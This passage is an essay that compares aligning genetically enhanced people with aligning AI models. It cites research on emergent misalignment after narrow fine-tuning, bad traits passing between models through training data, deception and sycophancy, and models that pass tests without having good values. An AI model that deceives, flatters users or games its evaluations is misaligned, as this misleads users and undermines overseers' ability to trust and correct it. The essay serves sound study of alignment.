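Behaviour can also depend on which part of life a person is thinking about. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, which determined how much money they received. Those who had just answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58% of the tosses, compared with 52% of those who had answered questions about everyday life. Similarly, misalignment returns when a prompt resembles a model's bad training. But a later study of bankers in other regions did not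 find the effect, so it may be specific to that bank.

In humans, a change in one area of behavior usually seems less likely to spread to others than it does in language models. Undercover police officers lie for months, and many remain honest with their families. Years of studying ethics seem to have little effect on whether philosophers answer emails or return library books. A person has memories of her life, relatives who would notice a change, and innate drives that still reward kindness after a spell of cruelty. A language model has nothing quite like these to counteract training on thousands of malicious examples in a row.

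The dopamine drugs that made some Parkinson's patients recklessly generous are in some ways a closer parallel, though they act on motivation directly instead of through experience. Anthropic's result suggests a more ordinary risk for enhanced children. If their school rewarded brilliant results without asking how the children got them, some might learn that cheating works and apply the lesson elsewhere.

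### Inspecting, copying and starting again

Millidge concludes that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI, mainly because we have so little control over human minds. Developers know the procedure by which a model learns, and they can read the reasoning it writes down before it answers. They can also study its internal activity undetected, whereas a person knows when she is in a brain scanner. Qureshi, summarizing a podcast interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, explains that researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as maliciousness and turn those traits up or down.

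Developers can put identical copies of a model into different situations and compare how they behave. Nobody can test whether the same person would stay kind both as a billionaire and as a dictator, because living one life would change them before the other. If a copy of a model behaves badly, developers can also restore an earlier version and train it differently. Millidge thinks we would have no acceptable way to do the same with an enhanced person.

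AI experiments are also much faster. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving the models' abilities. Each run took at most 48 hours. Millidge allows 20 years for an edited child to grow up, which is enough time for more than 3,600 such runs one after another.

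But developers can correct only the problems they notice. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that its tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Millidge also counts developers' complete control over training data as an advantage, but developers can evidently have that control and still not know what a model will learn. Betley and colleagues' training data consisted only of programming tasks, yet it changed how models answered questions about ruling the world. Qureshi also warns that when one model produces training data for another, bad traits may pass between them even after developers remove the visibly bad examples.

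The main reply to Millidge is that humans need less correction because they start much closer to human values. KH's assumption that values vary smoothly with a mind's structure supports this for modest enhancement. But AI systems may start closer than they seem to. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions the premise that AI systems built with anything like present methods would most want a world that humans find worthless, since their early training consists largely of human material. Millidge likewise observes that language models understand contemporary morality well, although it is possible to understand morality without caring about it, as sociopaths do.

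A mind that starts with nearly the right values may also drift away from them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* considers whether such a mind would instead tend to move towards them, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. It mentions several things that could push people away from those values, and enhanced people would face all of them. For example, powerful people tend to like advisers who agree with them, and people can make innocent mistakes about which new experiences or changes to themselves are safe.

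Invented numbers can illustrate how a better start compares with the chance to try again. Suppose half of all newly trained models have bad values, compared with 5% of enhanced children, and developers test each model and start again if it fails. If the test passes every good model and catches nine out of ten bad ones, about 9% of the models that pass will be bad, so a child is safer. If it catches 99 out of 100, only about 1% will be bad, so a model is safer. The two are equally safe when the test misses one bad model in 19. In practice, the test might also become less reliable with use, because developers who retrain a model until it passes may end up with one that passes without having good values.

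Copying also changes the risk, because ten thousand copies of one model would all share any flaw it had, while ten thousand enhanced children would include about 500 with bad values. The copies are safer if a single bad individual could cause a disaster, since there is a good chance that none of them is bad. But if a disaster would take a majority, the children are safer, because the other 9,500 could restrain the 500, whereas there might be nobody of equal ability to restrain the copies of a flawed model.

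### What AI results can tell us about enhanced people

Each change Joan might undergo resembles a different kind of AI experiment. If she inherited a fortune, she would be like an unchanged model in an unfamiliar situation, which is what Lynch and colleagues studied. If she could think better but had the same feelings, she would be a little like a model with more time to reason before it answers. Operating on her brain would be more like fine-tuning, and giving her the power to edit her own motives would be like letting a model choose its own further training.

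Editing an embryo is different because it changes the code, and then all the training happens again. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by altering models that had already finished learning, so their striking result is weak evidence about edited children. A closer comparison would be between a small model and a large one with the same training data and scoring. Developers often train larger models, but they usually change the data and scoring too, so they can't easily isolate the effect of greater ability alone.

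AI experiments can show that a kind of failure is possible, and so suggest what to look for in people. They show that a system can keep its abilities while its apparent values change, that training on a narrow task can have broad effects, and that a fix can pass the standard test and still fail elsewhere. Anyone assessing Joan after an operation should therefore watch how she behaves at work, under pressure, and with people who can do nothing for her, as well as in a calm interview in a clinic.

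We can't use the experiments to estimate how often enhanced people would fail. The 20% figure for GPT-4o depended on the model, the data and the choice of questions, and other experiments with similar data have produced much lower figures. None of those models had a hypothalamus, a childhood or a body. Good results would be just as hard to apply to people. If AI systems stayed kind as they became far more capable, it might be because developers had tested and corrected them at every stage, which nobody could do for a child.
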